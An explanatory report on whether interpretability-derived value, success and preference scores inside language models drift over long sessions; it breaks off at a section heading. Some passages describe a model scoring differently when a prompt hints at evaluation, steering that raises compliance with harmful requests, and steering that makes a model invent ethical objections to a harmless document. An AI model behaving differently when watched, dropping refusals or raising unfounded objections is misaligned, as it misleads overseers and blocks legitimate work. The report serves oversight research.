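# Stability of internal value scores in language models over long runs of varied prompts

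## What a value score inside a language model is, and what can change after release

A language model, the core of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. It computes long lists of numbers from the text it receives and does arithmetic on them. Researchers have found ways to reduce those lists to a single number that tracks, for instance, how likely the model's current attempt is to succeed or which of two tasks it would pick. This report calls such numbers value scores. They interest people who supervise an assistant because they provide evidence that does not depend on what the assistant writes about itself. For that purpose, the scores should stay stable when nothing relevant has changed.

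Suppose a hospital's AI assistant is asked to explain a discharge letter to a patient with heart failure, and a researcher reads a value score of 3.0 inside the model. The assistant then handles fifty unrelated requests, such as a staff rota, a translation into Polish and a question about parking, before it gets the discharge letter request again, word for word. If every request arrived in its own separate conversation, the score will still be 3.0, apart from rounding. If all fifty come before the letter in one long conversation, the score may well have moved, and only measurement can show by how much. No published study appears to have followed one score through a long run of unrelated prompts, so the evidence has to come from experiments that partly resemble this case.

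### From text to a score

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token position has its own list of numbers, called activations. The list is several thousand numbers long in the models that researchers usually study. An operation called attention updates the activations at each position with a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with the three-token context "refund order please", in which the last position takes 44% of its average from "order", 31% from "refund" and 25% from itself.

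These models attend only to earlier text, so later text cannot change the activations of text that came before it. In the hospital example, the morning's reading of the letter does not change. The second copy of the letter, which comes after fifty requests, may have different activations.

A language model chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the activations at the final position by each token's stored weights and adds up the products. A readout is the same calculation with weights that a researcher supplies. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, write their readout as w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction, which is a fixed pattern along which one can measure activity.

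With three numbers instead of several thousand, the sum fits on one line. Let the activation be x = (1, 2, 2), the direction w = (2, −1, 2) and the constant b = −1. Then

score = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + (2 × 2) − 1 = 3.

Suppose that after fifty other requests in the same conversation, the activation for the same letter is (1, 2, 1). The readout now gives 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 1. The score for the same item, read in the same way, has fallen from 3 to 1. This kind of change is called drift. The scores have no unit, and a 3 from one readout cannot be compared with a 3 from another.

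*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) instead uses the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction, which divides the sum of products by the lengths of both lists. Here both lengths are 3, so the cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44. The choice of formula affects how stable a score appears. If a long conversation doubled the activation to (2, 4, 4), the score from the first formula would rise from 3 to 7, but the cosine would not change.

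The weights in w come from examples. One method averages the activations over two contrasting sets of text, such as text from before and after a model finds the right answer, and subtracts one average from the other. Jiang and colleagues built their "value axis" this way. The other method trains a linear probe, a formula whose weights a computer adjusts until its output matches known answers. Gilg and colleagues used it to produce their "preference vector". A direction found by either method could accompany a behaviour without influencing it. Researchers test for influence by steering: they add the direction to the activations while the model runs and look for a change in behaviour. Adding w once to the toy activation gives (3, 1, 4) and raises the score from 3 to 12. If the model then acts more confidently, or picks a different task, the direction has some influence on that behaviour.

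Training sets the model's own weights, the billions of stored numbers that turn text into activations. A first stage teaches the model to predict text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, often using human judgements about which replies are better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this method to tasks for which nobody could easily write down a reward. In Gilg and colleagues' view, post-training makes a helpful assistant the model's default persona, the character it portrays unless prompted to portray another. The internal scores may predate post-training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* presents evidence that training by reward makes use of something already in the base model, an estimate of how well things are going.

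### Three meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the value of a state is the total reward that the program can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the expected amount, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If a program has a 70% chance of getting a reward of 1 two steps from now, and the discount is 0.9, its current state has a value of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Jiang and colleagues apply the idea more loosely to language models, treating value as the likelihood that the model's current course will achieve its goal. A value score that tracks this likelihood is a success score.

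A preference score predicts which of several tasks or outcomes the model would choose. Gilg and colleagues look for activity that represents how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, rather than what the thing is like. In their example, a model can represent an ice cream as good or as cold, and only "good" is an evaluation.

Values in the everyday sense are principles such as benevolence, honesty or respect for a patient's wishes. Researchers often study them in what a model writes and chooses, and the priorities that show up there are its expressed values. *Values in the Wild* (2025) by Saffron Huang and colleagues, which Gilg and colleagues cite, catalogues expressed values using logs of real conversations.

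The three can differ on a single request. Suppose someone asks the hospital assistant for a letter that exaggerates a patient's symptoms so that an insurer will pay for a treatment. The model can easily write fluent prose, so its success score could be high once it starts the letter. Its preference score for the task could still be low. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the readout of Gilg and colleagues placed harmful tasks below harmless ones on the same topics. The finished letter would express much care for the patient but little honesty. The success score also depends on what the model is trying to do. If it were trying to refuse, a high score would mean that the refusal was going well.

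Some experimental evidence supports keeping success and preference separate. When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, towards high value on the words of one option in a user's message, the model did not pick that option more often. They interpret this as evidence that the direction they steered along reflects confidence in the model's own course rather than the appeal of the option. A report that a model's "values drifted" could therefore refer to any of three quantities, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

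### Why separate conversations leave no trace

Once a model is in use, its weights no longer change with what it reads. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name that developers use to call Claude through its programming interface (API) refers to one fixed snapshot, and an updated version gets a new name. The activations, and any score a fixed readout takes from them, then depend only on the weights and the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. Servers store some intermediate results to save time, but these only replace calculations on the same text and carry over nothing from other conversations. So when the discharge letter returns in a fresh context, the model produces the same score from the same weights and text.

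The exception is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in which the chips add numbers depends partly on the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore affect the arithmetic, but only if they run at the same time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) puts the usual difference at a few units in the last stored digit.

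The number format determines how coarsely values are rounded, which is why *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) treats precision as critical to reproducibility. The next number after 1 that the 16-bit format BF16 can represent is about 1.008; in the standard 32-bit format it is about 1.0000001. Some large models also send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and Hydari and Iqbal note that this routing can interact with the make-up of the batch.

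Rounding differences should usually change a score only slightly when it is read on a fixed piece of text. They can affect a score read on the model's own reply more, because when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can flip the choice, and the rest of the reply may then differ. This happens even at "temperature zero", the setting at which the model always takes the top-scoring token, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it. At higher temperatures, the program draws tokens partly at random, so replies vary anyway. A researcher who compares scores over time does better to supply the same reply text each time. Rounding differences don't build up across fresh conversations, because each one starts from the same stored weights.

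### Routes by which earlier inputs reach later ones

A larger change has to come through the context or the weights. The most direct route is the text of the session, meaning the prompts and replies that share one context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface ordinarily keeps no record between calls, so the application sends the whole conversation again at every turn. (A trial feature can hold a conversation on the server, but only until five minutes after the last request.) Fifty earlier requests affect the fifty-first because the model processes all of them again or reuses stored results from processing them before. An application can also insert replies that the model never wrote, so a researcher can write the fifty exchanges in advance and give every model the same ones.

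Stored memory carries material from one session into the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as email, and the newer version of the feature keeps rewriting a summary of what it holds. A conversation that looks new to the user may therefore start with text summarized from earlier ones. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer version is off unless an administrator allows it, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it. An assistant that writes notes into a shared record and later retrieves them would have the same kind of memory.

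The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator places before the user's words. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps put one at the start of every conversation and that Anthropic revises it from time to time, though the revisions do not apply to the API. A revision can change the score of an identical request even if it contains nothing from earlier users, so anyone comparing scores from different months could mistake the change for drift.

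Long sessions can also fill the model's context window. Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter summary, which Claude writes itself, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. OpenAI offers a similar feature that returns the result in encrypted form. After compaction, only a paragraph or two about the fifty requests remains. The next item's score could move back towards its starting point if the discarded text had shifted it, or the summary could preserve that effect in concentrated form.

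A new model version changes the weights. The same text then gives different activations, and a readout fitted to the old version may no longer measure what it did. The version can change even when the name a user requests stays the same. For Claude models before the 4.6 generation, for example, Anthropic offers short aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot. Other people's conversations can have a lasting effect on a model only through a new version. OpenAI may train later models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not use chats from its business and healthcare workspaces.

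A model's behavior can change after release even when its weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, which at various points affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. A bug had deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt had capped the length of replies, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in both Opus models. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The complaints were about the quality of work, and the company reported no internal scores, but two of the three changes directly altered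 the context, which would shift a value score too.

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have measured such scores. Outsiders can read activations only in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out that the interfaces of most widely deployed models reveal at most the probabilities of the output tokens. Outside evaluators usually work under the same limit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access. Developers can read activations in their own closed models, and Gilg and colleagues cite work that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hospital that rents a closed assistant must ask the developer for the scores or judge from open models, which may behave differently.

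## Scores for how likely the model is to succeed

The best-documented success scores come from open models, mostly small ones. Researchers tested these scores on single tasks, such as a maths problem, a chat prompt or a maze. The experiments are still relevant to drift because they show what a success score responds to, and much of that may occur in a long session.

### The value axis

To find a direction for success, Jiang and colleagues needed text in which a model's chance of success changes at a known point, so they used a guessing game. The player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument. After each attempt, the user replies +1 or −1. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and the criterion stays the same for the whole game, which lasts three to eight paragraphs. The player works out the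 criterion between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on succeeds on the first try.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these games in Qwen3-8B's style, instead of having Qwen play them, so that they could choose where the discovery occurred. They then ran the finished conversations through Qwen and recorded its activations.

The researchers compute the value axis from the first paragraph the player writes in each game after discovering the rule. Suppose the rule is to include a dash and the player writes "The match ended late – nobody minded." They average the activations over the words after the dash and subtract the average over the words before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all games. The score of a new text is the cosine similarity between its activations and this axis, averaged over its tokens.

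The value axis was tested on games with 25 criteria that had not been used to build it. At layers 21 and 22 of Qwen3-8B, it separated words after the criterion was met from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "after" word scores higher than a randomly chosen "before" word. For example, if two "after" words score 0.5 and 0.3 and two "before" words score 0.4 and 0.1, the "after" word scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

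AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a long conversation lowered every score by 0.2. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the scores stay at the same level.

Word order also makes this result slightly weaker evidence. In every game, the "after" words come later in the paragraph than the "before" words, so a direction that tracked only position would do well on the held-out games too. The tests outside the games are more informative.

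In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 455 problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, and the researchers then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The score was higher on the word "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the score was higher on "no", so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. The score's average over the last ten tokens before the reply also separated problems on which the model mostly said "yes" from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. This tests the score against the model's stated confidence, which may differ from whether the answer was right.

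The score also fell just before the model backtracked, meaning that it changed course with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Jiang and colleagues plotted the average score in stretches of 500 tokens, up to 6,000 tokens into a solution. That is fairly long, but each solution deals with only one problem. The later averages also cover fewer solutions. Of the 2,966 solutions without backtracking, only 305 were long enough to reach the last stretch. The average can therefore rise or fall because shorter solutions drop out, even if the score doesn't drift within any solution.

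For code, the researchers took 225 correct solutions to programming puzzles and altered them in four ways. The correct version usually scored higher. The gap was largest when they shuffled the lines, with a Cohen's d of 1.05 (the two averages differed by 1.05 times the typical spread of the scores). Replacing variable names with single letters gave 0.69. The score was worse at separating correct code from code with logical bugs or syntax errors. A score for likely success should fall more for a bug than for renamed variables, because renaming ordinarily leaves a program working, so the score seems to respond partly to how orderly the code looks.

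The evidence that the axis influences behaviour comes from steering, which the researchers applied at layer 21 to every token of the prompt and reply. When steered towards high value, the model more often predicted that a half-finished AIME solution would turn out correct, and it backtracked less. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (notes that state what kind of data a function expects). Steering towards low value made it backtrack more and fill its code with rambling comments. If a score like this rose during a session for no good reason, the model might check its work less, which would matter in a clinic.

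### What moves the value axis score

The score varies greatly with the kind of request. Jiang and colleagues scored 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, each on its own and at the last token before the reply. The highest-scoring prompts included requests to pull a figure out of a supplied text and return it in a fixed format. The lowest-scoring included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of Swan Lake. Information extraction made up 33% of the top quarter and none of the bottom quarter. Open-ended requests made up 54% of the top quarter and 72% of the bottom quarter.

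A hospital assistant that copies drug doses into a form and then answers a question about a disputed health policy would probably produce a high score for the first task and a low one for the second. Over a morning of mixed work, the score would vary like this even if the model were perfectly stable. Drift can be seen only on anchor items, which are fixed test items repeated at intervals.

The trends in the Arena prompts were almost absent in Qwen's base model, the version before post-training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that post-training produced the trends. But they scored the base model with the axis built from the post-trained model's activations. If that axis fits the base model less well, the trends would also look flatter there.

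To study the effect of training more directly, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. The models picked their word 27% of the time before training and 88% after. The researchers then placed each option in turn in the assistant's reply and scored it. The word a model was trained to pick had the highest score in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would give, and in 36.2% after.

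Preference training raised the score, but much less than it changed the choices. Given the two averages, in at least half of the trials the model would pick its trained word even though another word scored higher on the value axis. Predictions of its choices based on this success score would therefore often be wrong.

The training also affected how the models wrote code. When the researchers asked 20 of these models to solve programming puzzles and use the preferred word in variable names, the programs were shorter and had fewer comments, as they had under steering towards high value. Other words did not have this effect, and in 11 models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect. A long session could contain many words that are irrelevant to the task but change how the model does it. Nobody has measured whether such effects add up, and the models in this experiment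 had been specially trained to prefer or avoid a word.

Ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers to school maths problems or multiple-choice science questions also raised Qwen3-8B's scores for answers to new questions from the same set, but not for answers on a harder maths test outside the training. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues say in the main text that they scored a fixed reference answer, but in the appendix that they scored the model's own answer. In the second case, the answer's wording would have changed along with the model's weights.

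Finally, Jiang and colleagues examined whether a sign that the model was being evaluated affected its value scores. They used a version of Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B that other researchers had trained on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a fictional company that evaluates AI. They built a new value axis for the Nemotron model and scored the same 50 coding questions under two system prompts, one of which mentioned Wood Labs. The trained model's value scores were higher under the Wood Labs prompt, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 if the scores follow a bell curve. The untrained model showed almost no difference, so the wording of the prompts alone does not explain the shift.

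Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and that they did not study whether larger models behave the same way. The Nemotron axis separated the held-out games less well, with an AUROC near 0.8. The researchers mainly tested situations where they already strongly expected a particular result. They also note that such an axis can be built in many reasonable ways, and that theirs may have picked up quirks of the guessing game.

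### Value neurons and temporal-difference errors

A different approach starts from value in the reinforcement-learning sense of expected total reward. A program can learn this quantity by comparing each estimate with the next one. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value and γ is the discount. If a program estimates a state's value at 0.5, receives no reward and moves to a state with an estimated value of 0.8, then with γ = 1 the error is +0.3. The result was better than expected, so the program raises its earlier estimate.

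*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) describes an early search for this signal inside a language model. Llama 3 70B played 30 rounds of a small game within one prompt, choosing left or right twice in each round and receiving a reward at the end. The researchers examined its activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the TD errors of a simulated learner. When the researchers set it to zero, Llama played worse. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama performed at about chance level, so they did not analyse it further.

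Llama's weights did not change during these games, so the rewards in the prompt were enough to change its internal estimates. A success score that works as intended should therefore change during a session when the model receives relevant information, such as a user rejecting an answer. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each game, so it remains unclear whether a single feature represents these estimates across tasks.

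Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a value signal in ordinary problem solving. By a "neuron" they mean a single number in the list of activations at one layer. They define value as the probability that the model, continuing from its present text, will end with a correct answer. Their readout is a small two-layer network, and they train it to make the TD errors small:

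loss = sum of δ² over all steps of a solution

The reward comes only at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the readout gives 0.6 after the question, 0.7 after the first step and 0.4 after the second, and the answer is correct. With a discount very close to 1, the errors are 0.1, −0.3 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The loss is the sum of their squares, 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.46. Training adjusts the readout to reduce this total over many solutions. For a question the model answers correctly seven times in ten, the best constant estimate is 0.7, so the readout learns something close to a probability.

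To find which neurons carry the information behind the score, Xu and colleagues removed inputs from the trained readout, starting with those that had the smallest weights. They took the score before the first word of the answer and measured how well it predicted whether the answer would be correct. It predicted this about as well when they kept less than 1% of the neurons, a few dozen out of several thousand. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

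The value neurons predicted success modestly, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four small models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.52 for the model's stated confidence and 0.62 for question length alone. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both sets. A readout that relied partly on text length could shift as a conversation grew, even if the task became no harder or easier. After the model had written its whole answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

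The neurons partly carry over between tasks. Sets found with school maths, contest maths and science questions overlapped more than expected by chance. A readout trained on contest maths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted success on school maths with an AUROC of 0.69. The team compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. When they kept 1% of neurons, the base model's set shared about 44% of its members with each of the other sets, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The value neurons therefore seem to predate the reinforcement learning. But more than half of the set differed, and Xu and colleagues expect that readouts may need refreshing when a model's behaviour changes substantially.

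The paper's most striking result comes from switching off value neurons in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The unaltered model solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 contest problems. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy to 37.0%, 13.6%, 29.4% and 1.2% for layers 2 to 5, an average of 20.3%. When the same number of random neurons were switched off instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%. Switching off the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on school maths from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

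Xu and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence. They caution that training the readout on different solutions might select different neurons. The chosen neurons may also overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large, and removing those could damage the model whatever they encode. The team ran controls for large activations, and the most harmful of these lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons in the same layer. They say an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

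General damage to the model could also explain the ablation result. Such damage might show up much more in reasoning than in recall, because a worked solution to a contest problem takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it, whereas a factual answer takes a few words. The ablation supports the view that reasoning depends on these neurons, but it is weaker evidence that they contribute by representing value.

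The same team describes "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. These neurons predict the TD error of each paragraph in a solution. To measure the actual errors, the team had the model finish the solution many times from the end of each paragraph. If 4 of 10 attempts succeed from just before a paragraph and 9 of 10 from just after it, the paragraph's error is about +0.5. The team kept only paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below -0.3. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across layers, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

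When three models wrote four versions of each paragraph, using the dopamine readout to pick the best one still raised their average score on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

The dopamine readout can miss some kinds of drift. Before training it, the researchers subtract each neuron's average over the response and divide by its spread. This step would remove a slow change that raised a neuron's activity equally throughout a response. The value readout doesn't use this subtraction, so it is the better of the two for detecting drift over a long session.

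Both readouts need tasks with a checkable result. Xu and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or models with more than 32 billion weights. A discharge letter, for example, has no answer key, so anyone training their value readout on such letters would first have to decide what counts as success.

### The functional welfare axis

The games and maths problems above contain many words that suggest success or failure. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to remove these associations in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* by using reinforcement learning to train several language models to navigate a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional tone. David Africa reports in *functional-wellbeing*, a separate replication, that reaching one emoji earned the model 20 points, reaching another lost it 10, and each ordinary step lost it 0.1.

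After training, the researchers compared the activations on moves that led to the rewarded emoji, the punished emoji and plain path. This gave them a reward direction and a punishment direction, which were nearly opposite. On tasks unrelated to mazes, adding the punishment direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and backtrack to an abnormal degree, while adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. The directions also separated correct from incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence.

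Han and colleagues found these effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, using directions taken from the trained ones. Most of the effects also persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good moves. They take these results as evidence that the model's estimate of how well things are going, relative to its goals, existed before the maze training. They call this estimate functional welfare and do not claim that the model experiences anything. In a short restatement of the work, *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* describes the maze as "mostly" neutral, which is fair because any emoji has some associations.

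The replication is still in progress and partly supports the finding. Africa reports the cosine between the two directions in the later layers. A cosine of −1 would mean they are exactly opposite. It was −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, close to the original −0.85, and −0.54 in Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze, it was +0.09. Qwen3-14B had a cosine of +0.15 early in training, so the opposition developed as the model learned the task.

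The smaller model's cosine of −0.54 calls for some caution because geometry alone could produce a similar value. In the original method, each direction is the average for one outcome minus a pooled average of the other two. If the three averages are equally far apart and the pooling is even, any two directions have a cosine of −0.5, whether or not the model represents outcomes as good or bad. The larger model's cosine is much more negative than that. For the smaller model, the steering results are stronger evidence than the angle.

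### Whether the three scores measure the same thing

All three could pass as answers to the question "is this going well?", but they were fitted to different things.

| Score | Fitted to | Form of the readout | Models | Evidence that it predates training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Words before and after a correct guess | One direction, read as a cosine | Qwen3-8B, one Nemotron model | Not studied |
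| Value neurons (Xu and colleagues) | Whether final answers were correct | Small network on a few dozen neurons | Mainly Qwen-2.5 7B and 14B | Overlapping neurons in the base model |
| Functional welfare axis (Han and colleagues) | Rewarded and punished moves in a maze | Two nearly opposite directions | Several model families | Steering works before maze training |

An estimate of how likely the model is to succeed could differ from an estimate of how well it has done so far. Suppose an assistant has failed four times to fix a spreadsheet formula and has just found the error. Its chance of success is now high, and a readout trained on final outcomes should reflect that, but the estimate of how well it has done so far might still be low. In a long session with many small failures and successes, the two could differ even if both are accurate.

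The main argument that the value axis and the functional welfare axis are related is that steering along either one changes both backtracking and expressed confidence. Jiang and colleagues regard the two axes as related but do not compare them directly. Similar effects are weak evidence that the axes are the same, because more than one direction can produce the same behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes another direction that causes backtracking in a model trained to reason. That direction does not cause backtracking in the base model, whereas the welfare directions work before any maze training. The paper also suggests that several directions may produce backtracking together.

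Jiang and colleagues also used their guessing games to build a second direction, the "boundary" axis, by comparing the paragraph written just before the first positive feedback with the one written just after it. When they added this direction to one option in a user's message, the model picked that option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. The value axis had no such effect on the choice, and they interpret the boundary axis as a general sense of how good something is. Two directions from the same model and the same games can therefore differ in their effects, which is another reason to test whether scores from different models and tasks measure the same quantity before treating them as if they do.

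A researcher could test this by building all three readouts in one open model, scoring the same few thousand prompts with each, and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. That would not be enough, since the difficulty of the prompts might drive all three scores, so the researcher could then steer along the value axis and check whether the value neurons and the welfare axis respond. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so finding that one score stays level through a long session would not show that the other two do.

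## Scores for what the model prefers and which principles it expresses

Researchers can check a success score against an answer key, but preferences have none, so a preference score has to start from the choices a model makes.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" ten times for each order of a pair, and the researchers recorded how often it picked each outcome. From these counts they worked out a utility for each of 500 outcomes, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. About 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs were enough.

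The order of the options matters because models sometimes favour one answer letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders gives a 50:50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

Their method, a Thurstonian model, treats each utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

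P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0 and about 0.84 at 1.

Suppose a hospital assistant picks translating a leaflet over drawing up a rota in 17 of 20 answers, and the rota over answering a complaint in 14 of 20. If every task has a variance of 0.5, the formula's denominator is 1. Φ reaches 17/20 at about 1.04 and 14/20 at about 0.52, so setting the complaint's utility at 0 puts the rota at 0.52 and the leaflet at 1.56. The formula then predicts that the leaflet will beat the complaint 94% of the time. If the model mostly picked the complaint instead, its preferences would be circular and no set of utilities would fit them well. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the comparisons that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for random answers.

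The predictions depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 10 to each of the three tasks' utilities would leave every prediction the same. If the preference score fell equally for every task during a session, that would therefore not be evidence that the model's preferences had changed.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether unrelated text changes the utilities. They put increasing amounts of software engineering text before the questions, over ten checkpoints, and tracked seven outcomes. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, and the researchers conclude that the preferences are stable. If those slopes are per checkpoint, the fastest-moving outcome shifted by about 0.6 in total on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, which is a small drift but perhaps not zero. The test measured the model's choices but not its internal activity.

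### From utilities to an internal score

Gilg and colleagues applied the same method to tasks. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba, saw two tasks at a time and completed the one they preferred. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real user requests, contest maths and harmful requests. The researchers then gave the model each task by itself, recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear readout to predict the task's utility. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Because the readout doesn't need a second task for comparison, it can score a single request in the middle of a session.

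On the test tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the measured utilities. An earlier report from the same project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that repeated measurements of Gemma's utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

A high correlation does not show that the readout detects how the model evaluates a prompt. Gemma tends to like maths and dislike harmful requests, so a readout that detected only the topic would also do quite well. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the readout on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

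They also trained a similar readout on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. This readout predicted the utilities less well than the readouts from Gemma and Qwen, especially on unfamiliar topics. The earlier report had used a very small encoder, and a commenter objected that the comparison was unfair. A much larger encoder then came close to matching Gemma's base model, whose correlation on unfamiliar topics was 0.63. Task content therefore carries a good deal of information about preferences, so showing that a score is evaluative requires tests in which the content stays the same.

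In one such test, the researchers put a sentence like "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task. They did this for eight subjects and compared the change in each task's score with the change in how often the model chose that task. For tasks on the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95, and the result held in both models. Matching the word "cheese" alone could not produce this correlation, since both sentences contain the word.

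A harder version set two preferences against each other. For instance, the model was told that it loved maths and hated cheese, then offered a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In the most fine-grained test, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence, about the character's interests, changed. When the version expressing a liking was compared with the version expressing a dislike, the matching task ranked first out of 50 on the readout in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

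### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt, added the vector to the activations on one task's words, and subtracted it on the other's. In Gemma, the chance of picking the boosted task rose from about 1% to about 99% as steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive. At the extremes, the added vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing some of the results, so the 1% and 99% figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

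The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, using a direction from layer 31. The later paper found that steering works best near layer 23, although the readout predicts best at layer 32. The choice of layer therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Steering also affected safety. Pushing Gemma towards high preference on every token raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Pushing one passage of a long business document towards low preference made the model invent ethical concerns in 49% of trials, even though the document had nothing wrong in it. A large drift in this score could therefore change what an assistant refuses or objects to, though these interventions may be far stronger than any drift in an ordinary conversation.

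### The same tasks under an evil persona

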